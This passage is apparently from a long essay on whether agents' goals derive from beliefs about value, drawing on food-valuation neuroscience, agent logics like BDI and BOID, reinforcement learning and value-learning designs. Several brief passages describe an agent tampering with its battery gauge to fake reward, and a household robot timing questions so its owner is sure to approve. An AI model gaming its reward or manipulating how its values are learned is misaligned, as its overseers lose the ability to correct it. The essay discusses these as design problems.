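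### Foods nobody has tasted

People can form an opinion of a food before trying it. To study how, neuroscientists in London and Oxford made 13 new foods, each from two familiar ingredients, such as a tea jelly and an avocado and raspberry smoothie. Nineteen people looked at the foods without tasting or smelling them, then chose between pairs in a brain scanner. As they chose, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rose with the value of the food they picked.

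Brain cells respond less strongly to something they have just responded to, so the researchers then had people imagine one food after another. Early in the experiment, imagining the tea jelly produced a weaker response just after imagining tea than just after imagining avocado. This happened in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. People were presumably using their memory of tea to represent the jelly. Imagining tea also weakened the prefrontal response to plain jelly, as though thinking about the combination had linked the two memories.

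These effects were generally weaker in another 20 people who had tasted each new food once beforehand. The effects also faded in the people who had not tasted the foods, after they had imagined them many times. People seem to build a representation of a new food from memories at first, and stop needing to once they have tasted it or thought about it enough.

These findings are good evidence that people can do the imagining that Pollock's account of judging plans relies on, and that the same brain area is active when they imagine and when they judge value. They do not show how people arrive at a value for the whole, including whether they add up the values of the parts as Pollock's agent would. The groups were small, and one of the differences between them fell just short of statistical significance.

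Still, Balleine's rats had to eat a food while hungry before they would work harder for it, whereas people could put a value on tea jelly without ever having tasted it. But these people had already tasted tea and jelly separately. Nobody has shown that people could do this with a food unlike anything they had eaten.

### Beliefs about nutrients

If value depends on beliefs, what people believe about a food should predict how much they value it. Shinsuke Suzuki and colleagues tested this in 2017 by having people bid for foods. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes this kind of auction, whose rules make it best for people to bid what a food is worth to them. The researchers also asked people what nutrients they thought each food contained. Beliefs about protein, fat, carbohydrate and vitamins predicted the bids. Activity in the outer part of the orbitofrontal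 cortex, an area just above the eyes, carried information about these nutrients, and the inner part seemed to combine them into an overall value.

This is only modest support for the theory that goals come from value beliefs. Believing that a food is full of protein is not the same as believing that it is good, and a Humean would expect the protein belief to affect the bids of anyone who wants protein. Desires might also influence beliefs, since someone who loves avocados may be more inclined to believe that they are full of vitamins.

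Other experiments suggest that nutrients can affect how much a food is valued without any beliefs about those nutrients. According to *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans*, macaques choose between foods based on particular nutrients, not just total energy. Macaques presumably have no beliefs about fat content. In *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods*, Khorisantono, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave people milkshakes with different amounts of fat and sugar. They found that the orbitofrontal cortex translated the feel of fat in the mouth into a value that guided eating. So a person might pay more for a fattier milkshake because of how it feels in her mouth, whatever she believes about its contents.

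### Mistaken forecasts of enjoyment

People who choose goals by what they expect to enjoy will sometimes pursue the wrong things, because people systematically mispredict their feelings. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure, a permanent academic job. The academics expected the decision to make a large difference to their happiness for several years. But among people who had already been through it, those denied tenure were about as happy as those who received it.

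David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that people make a similar mistake about places. Students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups thought that someone like them would be more satisfied in California. When people think about moving to California, they think about the weather, which is the main thing that differs, and forget how little of an ordinary day it affects. Pollock's traveller likewise thought about the sights and forgot the cramped seats.

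Psychologists disagree about how large these errors are. Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that some of the measurements exaggerate them. If a researcher asks people how they will feel about losing an election, and after the election asks how they feel in general, the second answer will be milder because people are also thinking about other things. Levine and her colleagues found much more accurate forecasts when both questions were about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error still appears in studies without this problem. The tenure study has a different weakness, because it compared different people instead of following the same people through the decision.

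Errors in forecasting feelings are consistent with the theory that goals come from beliefs about value, because beliefs can be false. But they matter to anyone deciding whether to build an agent that way, since it would make mistakes whenever it judged a situation by only the few features it was thinking about. It could improve by comparing its forecasts with what it later felt. People seem to be rather bad at this, perhaps because they seldom record their forecasts.

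None of these studies shows that the forecasts cause the goals. An academic who has wanted tenure for ten years may expect to be happy with it because he wants it so much. To find out, an experimenter would have to change people's forecasts and see whether their goals change too. The experimenter could easily tell some of the students how satisfied Midwesterners are, and then ask all the students where they would like to live.

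### Goals that an experimenter sets

In Pollock's theory, an agent first values something and then makes it a goal for that reason. Experimenters can easily reverse the order by telling people what to aim for. The coins in de Wit and colleagues' third experiment were pictures with abstract symbols on them. They were worth nothing outside the laboratory, except that the two people who collected the most would win cinema vouchers. People still worked for them for three days. After the experimenters announced the stock market crash, people held back from responding when a picture led to a coin that now lost them points.

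Romy Frömer, Carolyn Dean Wolf and Amitai Shenhav asked people to choose sometimes the best product in a set and sometimes the worst. Activity in the brain's value areas mostly followed how well the products suited the instruction, so a really bad product counted as a good result when people had to find the worst one. If these areas simply registered how much people liked the products, their activity should have gone up with the quality of the set under both instructions.

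Samuel McDougle and colleagues gave people an arbitrary picture as the target each time. Getting the target picture helped people learn which choices to make, much as winning points did, and brain areas that respond to ordinary rewards also responded to it. So a previously meaningless picture could work as a reward because the researchers had told people to aim for it.

These experiments are a difficulty for anyone who thinks that value always comes before goals. Pollock's best answer is that people had a reason to adopt the experimenter's goal. They expected to be paid, or to feel awkward if they did nothing, and the picture was valuable only as a means to getting paid or avoiding the awkwardness. The answer is reasonable, and a Humean would say much the same with desires in place of expected liking. But if activity in the brain's value areas can follow any goal that a person has for the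 moment, such activity doesn't show that the person expects to like anything. The brain area that tracked the value of the tea jelly may have been tracking how well the jelly suited the task of choosing something nice.

### Value without belief

All the behaviour in these experiments that responds to expected value could come from something simpler than a belief. To learn how good a food is when hungry, a rat needs only a stored value that goes up when the food tastes good. Preferences as Spurrett describes them are like this, and so are the estimates in many learning programs. Such a value can be too high or too low, but that doesn't make it a belief, because a thermometer reading can be wrong in the same way.

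Beliefs vary with the evidence, but a person can also reach a belief by reasoning, accept it on someone else's word, and give it up after learning that the grounds for it were bad. Standard devaluation experiments don't test whether a rat can do anything like this with the value it places on food, because the experimenter changes that value by making the rat sick or full.

People can show it, but they also seem to have stored values that don't depend on evidence they can recall. Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, showed people sequences of numbers, then asked them to recall the numbers and say what they would pay for another draw from the same sequence. The offers reflected more than the numbers people could remember. People may have kept a running impression of how good the sequence was while forgetting what was in it. But people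 can also keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it, so the finding is compatible with both explanations.

The students who stopped pressing when they heard that a reward would now cost them money are the clearest case of a belief changing behavior, since they had no other basis for stopping. But what they learned was a fact about money, which they already wanted. A better test of Pollock's theory would set a belief about enjoyment against a person's own experience. An experimenter could take people who have been quietly enjoying a juice and persuade them, with convincing but false records of their facial expressions, that they disliked it. If they then stop choosing the juice, their belief about their own liking has outweighed the value they learned by drinking it. If they sincerely say that they dislike the juice but keep choosing it, the learned value determines their choice,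 and the belief affects only what they say about themselves.

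## Agent programs that derive goals by rules

It is hard to tell whether a rat has beliefs about how good its food is. Researchers in artificial intelligence, however, have designed many agents with explicit beliefs and goals, and we can read these agents' programs to see what a goal depends on and work out what would make the agent give it up.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known design of this kind is the belief-desire-intention architecture. The agent's beliefs describe the world, its desires describe outcomes for it to bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed itself to. The design draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions are a distinct state of mind and not just combinations of beliefs and desires.

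Intentions make an agent more stable. Richmond Thomason's survey *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (2011) explains that they constrain later planning, because the agent has to remove any conflicts between them and its new plans. A man who intends to catch a plane, for example, can dismiss the idea of a nap without weighing it against the trip. *The role of goals in belief selection* summarises an influential rule by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, under which an agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has fulfilled the intention or no longer can.

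None of this explains where the goals come from. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg point out in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* that these models usually include either desires or goals but not both, and so pay little attention to how desires lead to goals. In practice, a programmer or user usually supplies the goals.

An agent can also have conditional goals, which become active when its sensors pick up new information. Thomason gives the example of a woman who sees smoke coming from her house while gardening and runs for help. He calls conditional goals "not full autonomy", though they give an agent new goals without anyone else issuing them.

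### A belief about rain and a belief about shelter

Suppose a programmer gives a robot the rule "if it rains, want shelter". The robot adopts the goal of getting shelter when it believes it is raining. This goal depends on a belief about the weather, and the robot has no belief about how good shelter is. The rule is a fixed desire that a belief triggers, so the robot is compatible with Hume's theory of motivation.

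Suppose that rain helps the robot by washing the dust off its solar panels. The robot will keep seeking shelter even if it knows this. A different robot might estimate what shelter is worth by comparing how well it has worked after staying out in the rain with how well it has worked after going in. When this robot found that it worked better after staying out, it would stop seeking shelter.

A program generates a goal from a value belief only if it estimates what the goal is worth and would drop the goal if evidence lowered that estimate enough. A permanent entry of 5 for shelter is just a fixed desire with a number attached. The programmer could improve the simpler robot by adding an exception for dusty panels, but then the programmer, not the robot, would have discovered that rain can be useful.

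Both robots can run on rules. OSCAR's design uses something like the rule "Adopt a goal if you expect to like it better than the alternatives." The condition in that rule is a belief about value, whereas the condition in the rule for wanting shelter is a fact about the weather.

### Desires as defaults

Most planning programs take their goals as given and never discard one for being impractical, though people do so all the time. Thomason describes someone who has long looked forward to a vacation and knows which places he wants to see. When he works out the details, he finds that the trip would cost too much and involve too much travelling, so he drops some of the places. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason, 2010), which first appeared in 2000, proposes a logic for this kind of reasoning.

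The logic treats both beliefs and desires as default rules, which yield a conclusion unless something rules it out. Thomason calls a provisional desire a "wish" and one that survives conflicts with beliefs and other desires a "want". Wants serve as goals. Suppose a hiker has these three rules, where B marks a belief and D marks a desire:

- B: it will rain.
- B: if it rains, I will get wet.
- D: if it rains, I will not get wet.

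The last rule represents the hiker's desire to stay dry. A desire rule applies only if its condition holds, its conclusion is consistent with everything else the agent ends up accepting, and no applicable beliefs contradict that conclusion. The hiker's beliefs imply that he will get wet, so he has to accept that. If desires could override beliefs, he could conclude that he would stay dry just because he wanted to.

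Suppose the hiker would also like to change into dry clothes, but going home to do so would mean two more hours of walking, which he would rather avoid. The logic then gives two consistent sets of conclusions, which Thomason calls "extensions". In one, the hiker gets dry and walks for two more hours, and in the other he stays wet and avoids the walk. Thomason leaves such choices to numerical utilities rather than to the logic, though he doubts that the usual methods would settle this one satisfactorily.

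Putting beliefs first doesn't prevent all wishful thinking. A woman who would like decaf coffee and knows she can have it only if the café has some could infer that the café must have some. None of her beliefs contradicts this. Thomason's solution was to add planning. The agent first infers what it would like, then pairs this with a possible plan, and keeps the pair only if its beliefs and the plan's steps are enough to show that the plan will work. Ordering decaf passes this test if the woman already has reason to believe that the café has it.

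Thomason's logic can explain why an agent gives up a goal, but beliefs about value can't produce a goal in it. The man drops places from his itinerary because he can't satisfy all his desires at once, not because he has learned that he wouldn't enjoy those places. A hiker who discovered that he liked getting wet would still have the rule about staying dry, unless someone removed it.

Thomason recognised part of this problem. Default logic provides no way to infer new rules, and he thought a realistic agent would have too many wishes for anyone to enter by hand. Pollock made a similar argument against writing a list of values into a sophisticated agent. But Thomason was not sure that people infer their desires at all, since many seem to be felt rather than inferred. He had not implemented the logic, and he said its most obvious weakness was the lack of good ideas about how to implement it.

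### Goals as preferences

In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) tried to define an agent's goals in terms of its preferences. They proved that an agent with several goals would be indifferent between nearly all situations in which it achieves only some of them, if having p as a goal meant preferring every situation in which p is true to every situation in which p is false.

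Suppose a robot has three parcels to deliver. On this definition, any outcome in which parcel 1 arrives is at least as good as any outcome in which it doesn't, so delivering only parcel 1 is at least as good as delivering only parcels 2 and 3. But the same is true of parcel 2, so delivering parcels 2 and 3 is at least as good as delivering only parcel 1. The robot must therefore be indifferent between delivering one parcel and delivering two. It can distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure.

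They proposed instead that p is a goal if the agent prefers p to not-p, all else being equal. The robot now compares delivering parcels 1 and 2 with delivering only parcel 1, and prefers to deliver both. The definition doesn't determine whether parcel 1 matters more than parcel 3, so the robot needs further preferences to settle that.

This definition also reveals a mistake that planning programs can make. Many of them split a goal such as "p and q" into the separate goals p and q. But someone who wants a pair of gloves may prefer having neither glove to having just one. If a program split her goal into getting a left glove and getting a right glove, and the shop had only left ones, it would buy her a glove she would rather not have.

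The definition requires the preference to hold in every possible set of circumstances. If a robot would rather not deliver a parcel that was leaking acid, delivery would not be one of its goals, even if parcels almost never leaked. Pollock's expected values avoid this problem because a very unlikely bad outcome hardly affects the average. Doyle and colleagues do consider how desires change when an agent's knowledge restricts the situations it compares, so a robot that knew its parcel was intact could ignore the possibility of a leak.

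Their account is compatible with both views. If a programmer fixes the robot's preferences, its goals come from fixed desires. If the robot bases its preferences on estimates of what each delivery is worth, its goals come from beliefs about value. In a survey, Thomason points out that artificial intelligence research on preferences is mostly about extracting them from a user or customer, whereas people often have to work out their own. Someone reading a menu may not know whether she prefers the fish at that price until she has thought about it.

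### Ranking beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

Thomason's hiker has only beliefs and desires, but people also have to deal with promises and earlier plans. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) extended his approach to an agent with four components, which produce its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. They listed fifteen types of conflict within and between these components, such as wanting to smoke in an office where smoking is forbidden.

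The agent resolves these conflicts by ranking the components. There are 24 possible rankings, but Broersen and colleagues considered only the six that put beliefs first, since the others allow wishful thinking. They call an agent selfish if its desires override its obligations, and social if the reverse is true. The program applies all the belief rules it can, then a rule from the next component. It then applies the belief rules again to the result, and continues this way until no more rules apply.

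In one of their examples, an agent intends to go to a conference, and its secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent is obliged not to spend too much on the trip but would like a good hotel. A social agent ends up in a cheap hotel and a selfish one in a better hotel. The researchers wrote a prototype in the programming language Prolog to try out examples like this. They show that the rules work as intended, but not that the agent would cope with situations its designers hadn't described.

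Some conflicts can't be settled one at a time. Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but he can't do both. If he decides to let Bob down, he will also be obliged to tell him. Leaving the task undone may do little harm, but failing to tell Bob will make Al seem unreliable. An agent that considered only the two promises would overlook this obligation, so BOID can work out several complete sets of conclusions before it selects one.

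The rankings do not depend on how much is at stake. A social agent, whose obligations come first, will give up even its strongest desire to meet a trivial obligation that conflicts with it. Broersen and colleagues suggested attaching gains and losses to the rules but left this for later research. In the version they built, a desire rule fires when its condition holds and nothing of higher priority blocks it, so the agent's goals come from triggered rules rather than from beliefs about value.

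A later version of BOID comes a little closer to value beliefs. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, object that the original rules are merely reactive. They imagine an agent that passes a drowning child on the way to a lunch it has promised to have with a friend. A programmer can make the original BOID save the child by giving the rule for helping the child a higher priority, but the agent's reasoning won't include the reason for that priority. The new version adds rules that work backwards from a purpose, such as "in order to save a life, help the child".

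These rules make the agent's reasoning more explicit and let it justify particular goals by values it accepts. But each chain of purposes ends in a rule with no further condition, so the agent still takes some purposes for granted. Similarly, the man in Hume's example exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain.

### Beliefs that support a goal

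Paglieri and Castelfranchi's slides *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (2006) give beliefs a larger role. They claim that an agent with beliefs can't activate, keep or pursue any goal its beliefs don't support, and describe four stages at which different beliefs matter.

| Stage | Beliefs that matter | Example: wanting a swim |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Something associated with the goal is happening | It is hot |
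| Evaluation | The goal is already achieved, will happen anyway or is impossible | The pool is closed |
| Deliberation | What the goal costs, what it conflicts with, its value and its urgency | The swim would use up the time for shopping |
| Checking | The agent lacks the ability, the opportunity or the means | I can't find my swimming costume |

A goal that passes the deliberation stage becomes a chosen goal. It becomes an intention when the agent also chooses an action and believes that the action will achieve the goal. Paglieri and Castelfranchi disagree with Bratman because they build intentions out of goals and beliefs.

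This model explicitly includes value beliefs, but they come in late. The heat activates the wish for a swim through an existing association, before the agent has considered what a swim would be worth. Value beliefs then help the agent choose between conflicting goals. If no other goal conflicts with the swim and the agent accepts what the swim would require, it becomes a chosen goal without any belief about its value. *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007), which developed the model, describes the process as leading "from a mere desire to a proper intention".

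The model is therefore a version of the mixed position, in which candidate goals come from desires and beliefs about a goal's value can help the agent reject it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi were not sure that value beliefs were needed even for rejecting goals. They asked whether preferences could be used instead, and whether emotional arousal could activate a goal without any belief.

### Goals formed when events defy expectations

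An agent in a changing environment sometimes needs a goal that nobody gave it. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, distinguishes changing plans from changing objectives. Before December 1941, for example, the United States pursued peace with the Axis powers, but soon afterwards it had a different objective.

Goal-driven autonomy is a design for programs that change their goals. As *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes it, the planner produces a plan and a set of expectations about what should be true as the agent carries it out. The agent compares these expectations with what it observes. When they don't match, it looks for an explanation and decides whether to adopt a new goal. For example, an agent controlling a ship might expect open water but find floating wreckage, infer that another ship had sunk, and adopt the goal of searching for survivors.

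Molineaux, Klenk and Aha built a program of this kind, ARTUE, and tested it in a simulation that the US Navy used for training (*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, 2010). They concluded that it could perform well in a complex environment and that every component was necessary. This is good evidence that a program can usefully change its goals while running, but it doesn't show that ARTUE had beliefs about what those goals were worth. A rule can trigger a goal in response to a surprise without any such belief.

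A surprise doesn't always require a new goal. An unexpected brass band in the street, for example, may not affect anything a delivery robot has to do. To tell which surprises matter, the robot needs either a rule written for that purpose or a way to estimate what could be gained or lost.

Some goal-reasoning programs compare goals numerically. *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* describes agents that choose goals for underwater vehicles by weighing costs against rewards. If an operator assigns the rewards, such an agent can calculate which goal to pursue next but can't discover that a goal was never worth pursuing.

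More recent programs still tend to start from objectives or directives people supply. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) presents a planner that generates new goals by breaking higher-level objectives into more specific ones. A Humean would see this as deriving means from ends.

The agents in *R-HTN* (2026) can depart from a user's instructions because they have built-in directives, such as staying out of a red zone. One type of agent reacts only when it is already in the zone. Another checks several steps ahead whether its plan will take it there, and a third tries to repair the plan so that it avoids the zone and still achieves the user's goal. When such an agent refuses an order, it is obeying a fixed directive that takes priority over the order, even though it may look independent. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)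 likewise finds that how current systems form goals remains largely domain-specific.

### A closed bridge and an unwanted parcel

Suppose a robot is taking a parcel to a customer across a river. On the way it learns that the bridge is closed, though it could use another bridge an hour away. It then learns that the customer no longer needs the parcel.

A simple belief-desire-intention robot starts with the goal of delivering the parcel and an intention to cross the usual bridge. When it learns that the bridge is closed, it drops that intention because it can't carry it out. It keeps the delivery goal and adopts the subgoal of reaching the other bridge. The customer's message gives it no reason to believe that the parcel has arrived or that it can't arrive. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, summarised above, the robot therefore keeps its intention to deliver, drives for an hour and hands over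 a parcel that nobody needs. To prevent this, the programmer has to add a condition for cancelling deliveries.

A robot that used Thomason's logic might have the desire rule "if a customer needs a parcel, the parcel will arrive". The closed bridge doesn't affect this rule, so the robot looks for another plan. If it also has a default desire to avoid long drives, it gets two extensions, one in which it makes the delivery and one in which it avoids the drive, and the logic doesn't determine which one it acts on. When the robot learns that the customer doesn't need the parcel, the rule's condition no longer holds, so the robot drops the goal. But if the programmer had written "if a customer has ordered a parcel, the parcel will arrive", the goal would remain, because the customer did order it.

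A robot with goal-driven autonomy expects to find the bridge open. When it meets a barrier, it infers that the bridge is closed, and a rule may give it the goal of warning the dispatcher. It also makes a new plan for the delivery. The customer's message affects it only if it expected the customer to still need the parcel. If so, another rule may replace the delivery goal with the goal of returning the parcel to the depot. If its expectations were only about roads and positions, the message will not contradict them, and the robot will continue the delivery.

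In each of these designs, the robot gives up an unwanted delivery only if the programmer has anticipated something like the customer's message. A robot that estimated what deliveries were worth could respond without a special rule. Suppose it has learned from past orders that a parcel like this is worth about 10 to a customer who needs it. The trip reduces that value by 2 over the usual bridge and by 7 over the other one. The robot could instead sort parcels at the depot, which has a net value of 5.

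While the usual bridge is open, the delivery is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot makes the delivery its goal. When the bridge closes, the delivery is worth only 10 − 7 = 3, and the robot goes back to sort parcels. If the customer also doesn't need the parcel, the delivery is worth −7, and the robot shouldn't make it even if it has nothing else to do. The robot can also respond to less definite news, such as that the customer has borrowed what he needs for a week. If the robot now estimates that the parcel is worth 6 to him, the delivery is worth only 4 even by the usual bridge, so sorting is still better.

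This robot's goal of delivering the parcel comes from a value belief, but the programmer fixed the assumption that benefits to customers count. A Humean can therefore say that the robot wants to benefit customers. Programs trained by reward can learn estimates like these from experience, but they also need something fixed to learn from.

A hospital might still prefer a robot with a rule for delivering insulin, because a robot that estimated what each delivery was worth could get it wrong and sort parcels while a patient waited. With fixed rules, the programmer can also tell in advance which goals the robot might adopt. A reasonable compromise would be to use a rule for insulin, with a condition for cancelling the delivery, and let the robot estimate the value of everything else.

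## Learning agents with fixed rewards, learned values and self-chosen goals

A robot can learn what situations are worth only if it gets some measure of how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error, that measure is the reward, a number that scores each step. The program uses rewards to learn values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow from each state. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might get a reward of 1 for every gram of dust it picks up. It gets no reward for standing in the doorway of a filthy room, but the doorway has a high value because it leads to a lot of dust.

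Pollock's agent has a similar division between liking and expected liking. The designer supplies the scoring, and experience supplies the estimates.

### Learning what a key is worth

Most of these programs give less weight to later rewards by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away. Pollock would discount later feelings only for the risk of not living to have them, so he could accept a factor of 0.9 for an agent with a 10% chance of breaking down at each step.

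Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for opening a door and nothing for anything else. It needs a key, which it picks up one step before it reaches the door. Being at the door with the key is worth 10, so having just picked up the key is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The robot can learn these values without knowing anything about locks. It starts with zeros, and after each step it corrects the value of the state it has just left:

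V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the robot has left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it got on the way. The bracket is the difference between the robot's new estimate of what s is worth and its old one. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that difference the robot adds to its old estimate.

With a learning rate of 0.5, the first trip doesn't change the key's value, because the door still has a value of 0. Opening the door gives a reward of 10, so the door's value rises to 5. On the second trip the key's value rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, and on the third it reaches 4.5. After many trips the key's value settles near 9 and the door's near 10.

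### Bricking up the door

Suppose somebody bricks up the door. The robot tracks its location and whether it has the key, but it cannot register the bricks. It fetches the key, goes to the door and gets nothing.

| Failed trips | Stored value of the key | Stored value of the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 |

The first failure doesn't change the value of the key, because the robot updated that value on the way to the door, before anything had gone wrong. If the robot could do something else worth 5, it would still make three useless trips before it switched to it.

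A different robot might store a model of what each action in the building leads to, and compute values from the model when it needs them. Once it learns about the bricks, it works out that the key leads to a door that won't open. The key is now worth 0, so the robot drops it as a goal without making a trip. Rats that pass a devaluation test also behave as if they computed the value of pressing the lever.

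Computing takes time, so some programs combine the methods. Richard Sutton's Dyna programs, from the early 1990s, used a model to simulate steps and corrected their stored values from the results. Peter Dayan suggested in 1993 that an agent could store how often, and how soon, each state leads to each other state, and multiply these figures by the current rewards. If such a robot learned that opening the door no longer brought a reward, it would stop fetching the key at once. But if it learned that the door was bricked up, it would keep fetching the key until it had relearned which states follow which. An animal could therefore pass a devaluation test without being able to work out the consequences of a new obstacle.

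The robot with the model plans how to get the key, so the key is its goal in the full sense. The robot with stored values moves towards whatever has the higher value, and may do so without a plan.

### Is a learned value a belief?

A learned value resembles a belief in that experience tends to correct it. The philosopher Peter Railton argues that our emotional responses are also learned and can reflect drawbacks, benefits and risks quite accurately. On this view, feeling drawn to something is a bit like expecting it to be good, and the feeling can be wrong in the same way.

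In 1978 Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from states that carry information but are cut off from most of a person's reasoning. A belief can combine with nearly any other belief to produce a new one. The key's stored value can't do this, which is a reason to think it isn't a belief. Even if we gave the robot a camera and a separate record that the door was bricked up, the value would stay at 9 until the robot had failed a few times.

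A computed value is a much better candidate for a belief by Stich's standard, because it follows from other things the robot has stored and changes when they change. But it is a belief about future reward, so it counts as a value belief only if reward plays the role that liking plays in Pollock's theory. Fred Dretske instead held that a desire for something is the state that makes getting it rewarding. On his view, the robot's desire would lie in the reward for opening doors, and its learned values would only serve that desire.

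That makes the robot a Humean agent. Pollock's defenders can answer that a reward need not specify what to pursue. A robot rewarded for having a full battery still has to discover that the charging station is worth visiting. This answer works less well for the door, because the designer has practically written the goal into the reward.

### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent with basic likes and dislikes that learning can't change. They come from an "intrinsic cost", which measures something like pain or hunger. A "critic" learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent uses a model of the world to imagine the results of possible actions, and chooses the actions with the lowest total cost. Another module can change the weights on different parts of the cost, so the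 agent may care more about energy at one time and safety at another.

This is close to Pollock's design, with the sign reversed. LeCun had proposed the whole agent but not built it. In 2025 he and colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned mainly from video and could plan the movements of a robot arm. People gave the arm its goals as pictures of the result they wanted, so the experiments tested the world model but not whether an agent could get sensible goals from a fixed cost and a critic.

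Fixing the reward also doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue what the designer intended. A robot rewarded for a full battery might learn to tamper with its battery gauge. Pollock's notion of likability rules this out, because the robot would dislike its situation if it knew the battery was empty. But it doesn't rule out taking a pill that makes the agent love counting sand, because the agent would then enjoy doing so without having any false beliefs. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the agent judge future situations by its present likes.

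### Goals chosen for what they teach

Some programs get no reward for any particular result and choose what to practise. They can choose by expected learning progress, which is how fast they expect to improve. Suppose a robot's success rate at stacking blocks has risen from 30% to 50% over its last hundred attempts. Its success rate at opening a drawer has risen from 98% to 99%, and its success rate at catching a blowing leaf has stayed at 10%. The robot practises stacking, because it has little left to learn about opening the drawer and seems to learn nothing from trying to catch the leaf.

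Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built a program of this kind, called CURIOUS, in 2019. It controlled a simulated robot arm and favoured goals on which its success rate was changing quickly, whether up or down, so it went back to skills it was starting to forget. It also learned to spend less time on goals that were impossible. MAGELLAN (2025) uses a language model to predict progress on goals it hasn't practised, based on their similarity to goals it has practised.

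The robot would stop stacking blocks if it expected to learn less from doing so, which makes it more like Pollock's agent than like the rule-based agents that want shelter whenever it rains. But it estimates how much it will learn, and its designer decided that learning was what mattered. The designer usually also supplies the list of possible goals. A Humean can say that the robot has one fixed desire, to improve.

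This would be an odd desire to rely on, because once the robot can stack blocks reliably, it has no more reason to stack them, even if a stack would be useful to someone else.

### Uncertainty about which utility function is right

A designer who doesn't trust any fixed reward can make the agent uncertain about what to pursue, as Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. According to *value learning*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, he thought ordinary reinforcement learning could lead an agent to maximise particular rewards at the expense of what people value. His agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. Each function assigns a number to every possible course of events.

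The forum discussion *value learners and wireheading* explains how the agent chooses. It considers every history that might follow from an action, and evaluates each history with the probabilities it would assign to the utility functions if that history came about. In symbols, the score of an action a is

Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

The outer sum runs over the possible histories h, which include everything the agent does and observes, and the inner sum runs over the utility functions U.

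Suppose a household robot is 70% sure that its owner wants her desk tidied, which would make tidying worth 10. Otherwise she wants her papers left where they are, and tidying would be worth −20. Leaving the desk alone is worth 0. Tidying without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. Now suppose the robot can ask her first, which subtracts 1, and can trust her answer. It will then tidy only if she wants it to, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The robot therefore asks, and if she says no, tidying stops being a goal.

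Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a related design in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot both get the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. The robot learns this by watching her, so she has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

These agents come closest to deriving goals from beliefs about what is worth pursuing. But the designer still fixes the starting probability of each utility function and the rule for updating it. If a utility function starts at zero, no evidence can raise its probability. If the rule treats "leave my papers alone" as a sign that the owner wants a tidy desk, the robot will tidy the desk, and the owner can't correct it by talking to it.

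The formula makes this objection more precise. Once the designer has chosen the pool of functions and the updating rule, the part in brackets is a single number for each history, so the agent behaves exactly like one with a single, permanent utility function over histories. A Humean can describe the household robot as having a fixed desire to do whatever its owner indicates she wants.

Learners of plain facts also start with assumptions, but a person with bad assumptions about the weather will make predictions that fail. An agent with a bad rule for learning values may never discover the mistake, because nothing it observes has to conflict with "tidying is good". This is less of a problem in Hadfield-Menell's version, because a theory of what a person wants also predicts what she will do. But the robot still has to assume something about how well her actions reflect her wants, and people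 often act against what they want.

An agent that learns its values may also have a reason to interfere with the learning process. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when this happens. Suppose the household robot notices that its owner always says yes to tidying just before guests arrive. If its rule treats every yes alike, asking at that moment has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 6. A robot that formed its beliefs properly would give less weight to an answer it had arranged to get. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

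Suppose the owner of the robot with the key says that she would rather keep the door shut. A robot with a fixed reward for opening the door will keep opening it. A robot that follows learning progress will already have stopped because it has mastered the lock, regardless of what she said. A robot that is uncertain about what she wants will leave the door alone, provided that its rule treats her words as evidence of what she wants.

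### Preferences in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn first to predict text and then to act as helpful assistants. Part of the second stage uses rewards to adjust the model, but the rewards normally stop when people start using it. Nobody writes a list of goals into the finished model, so researchers have to find any preferences it may have by experiment.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would account for the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

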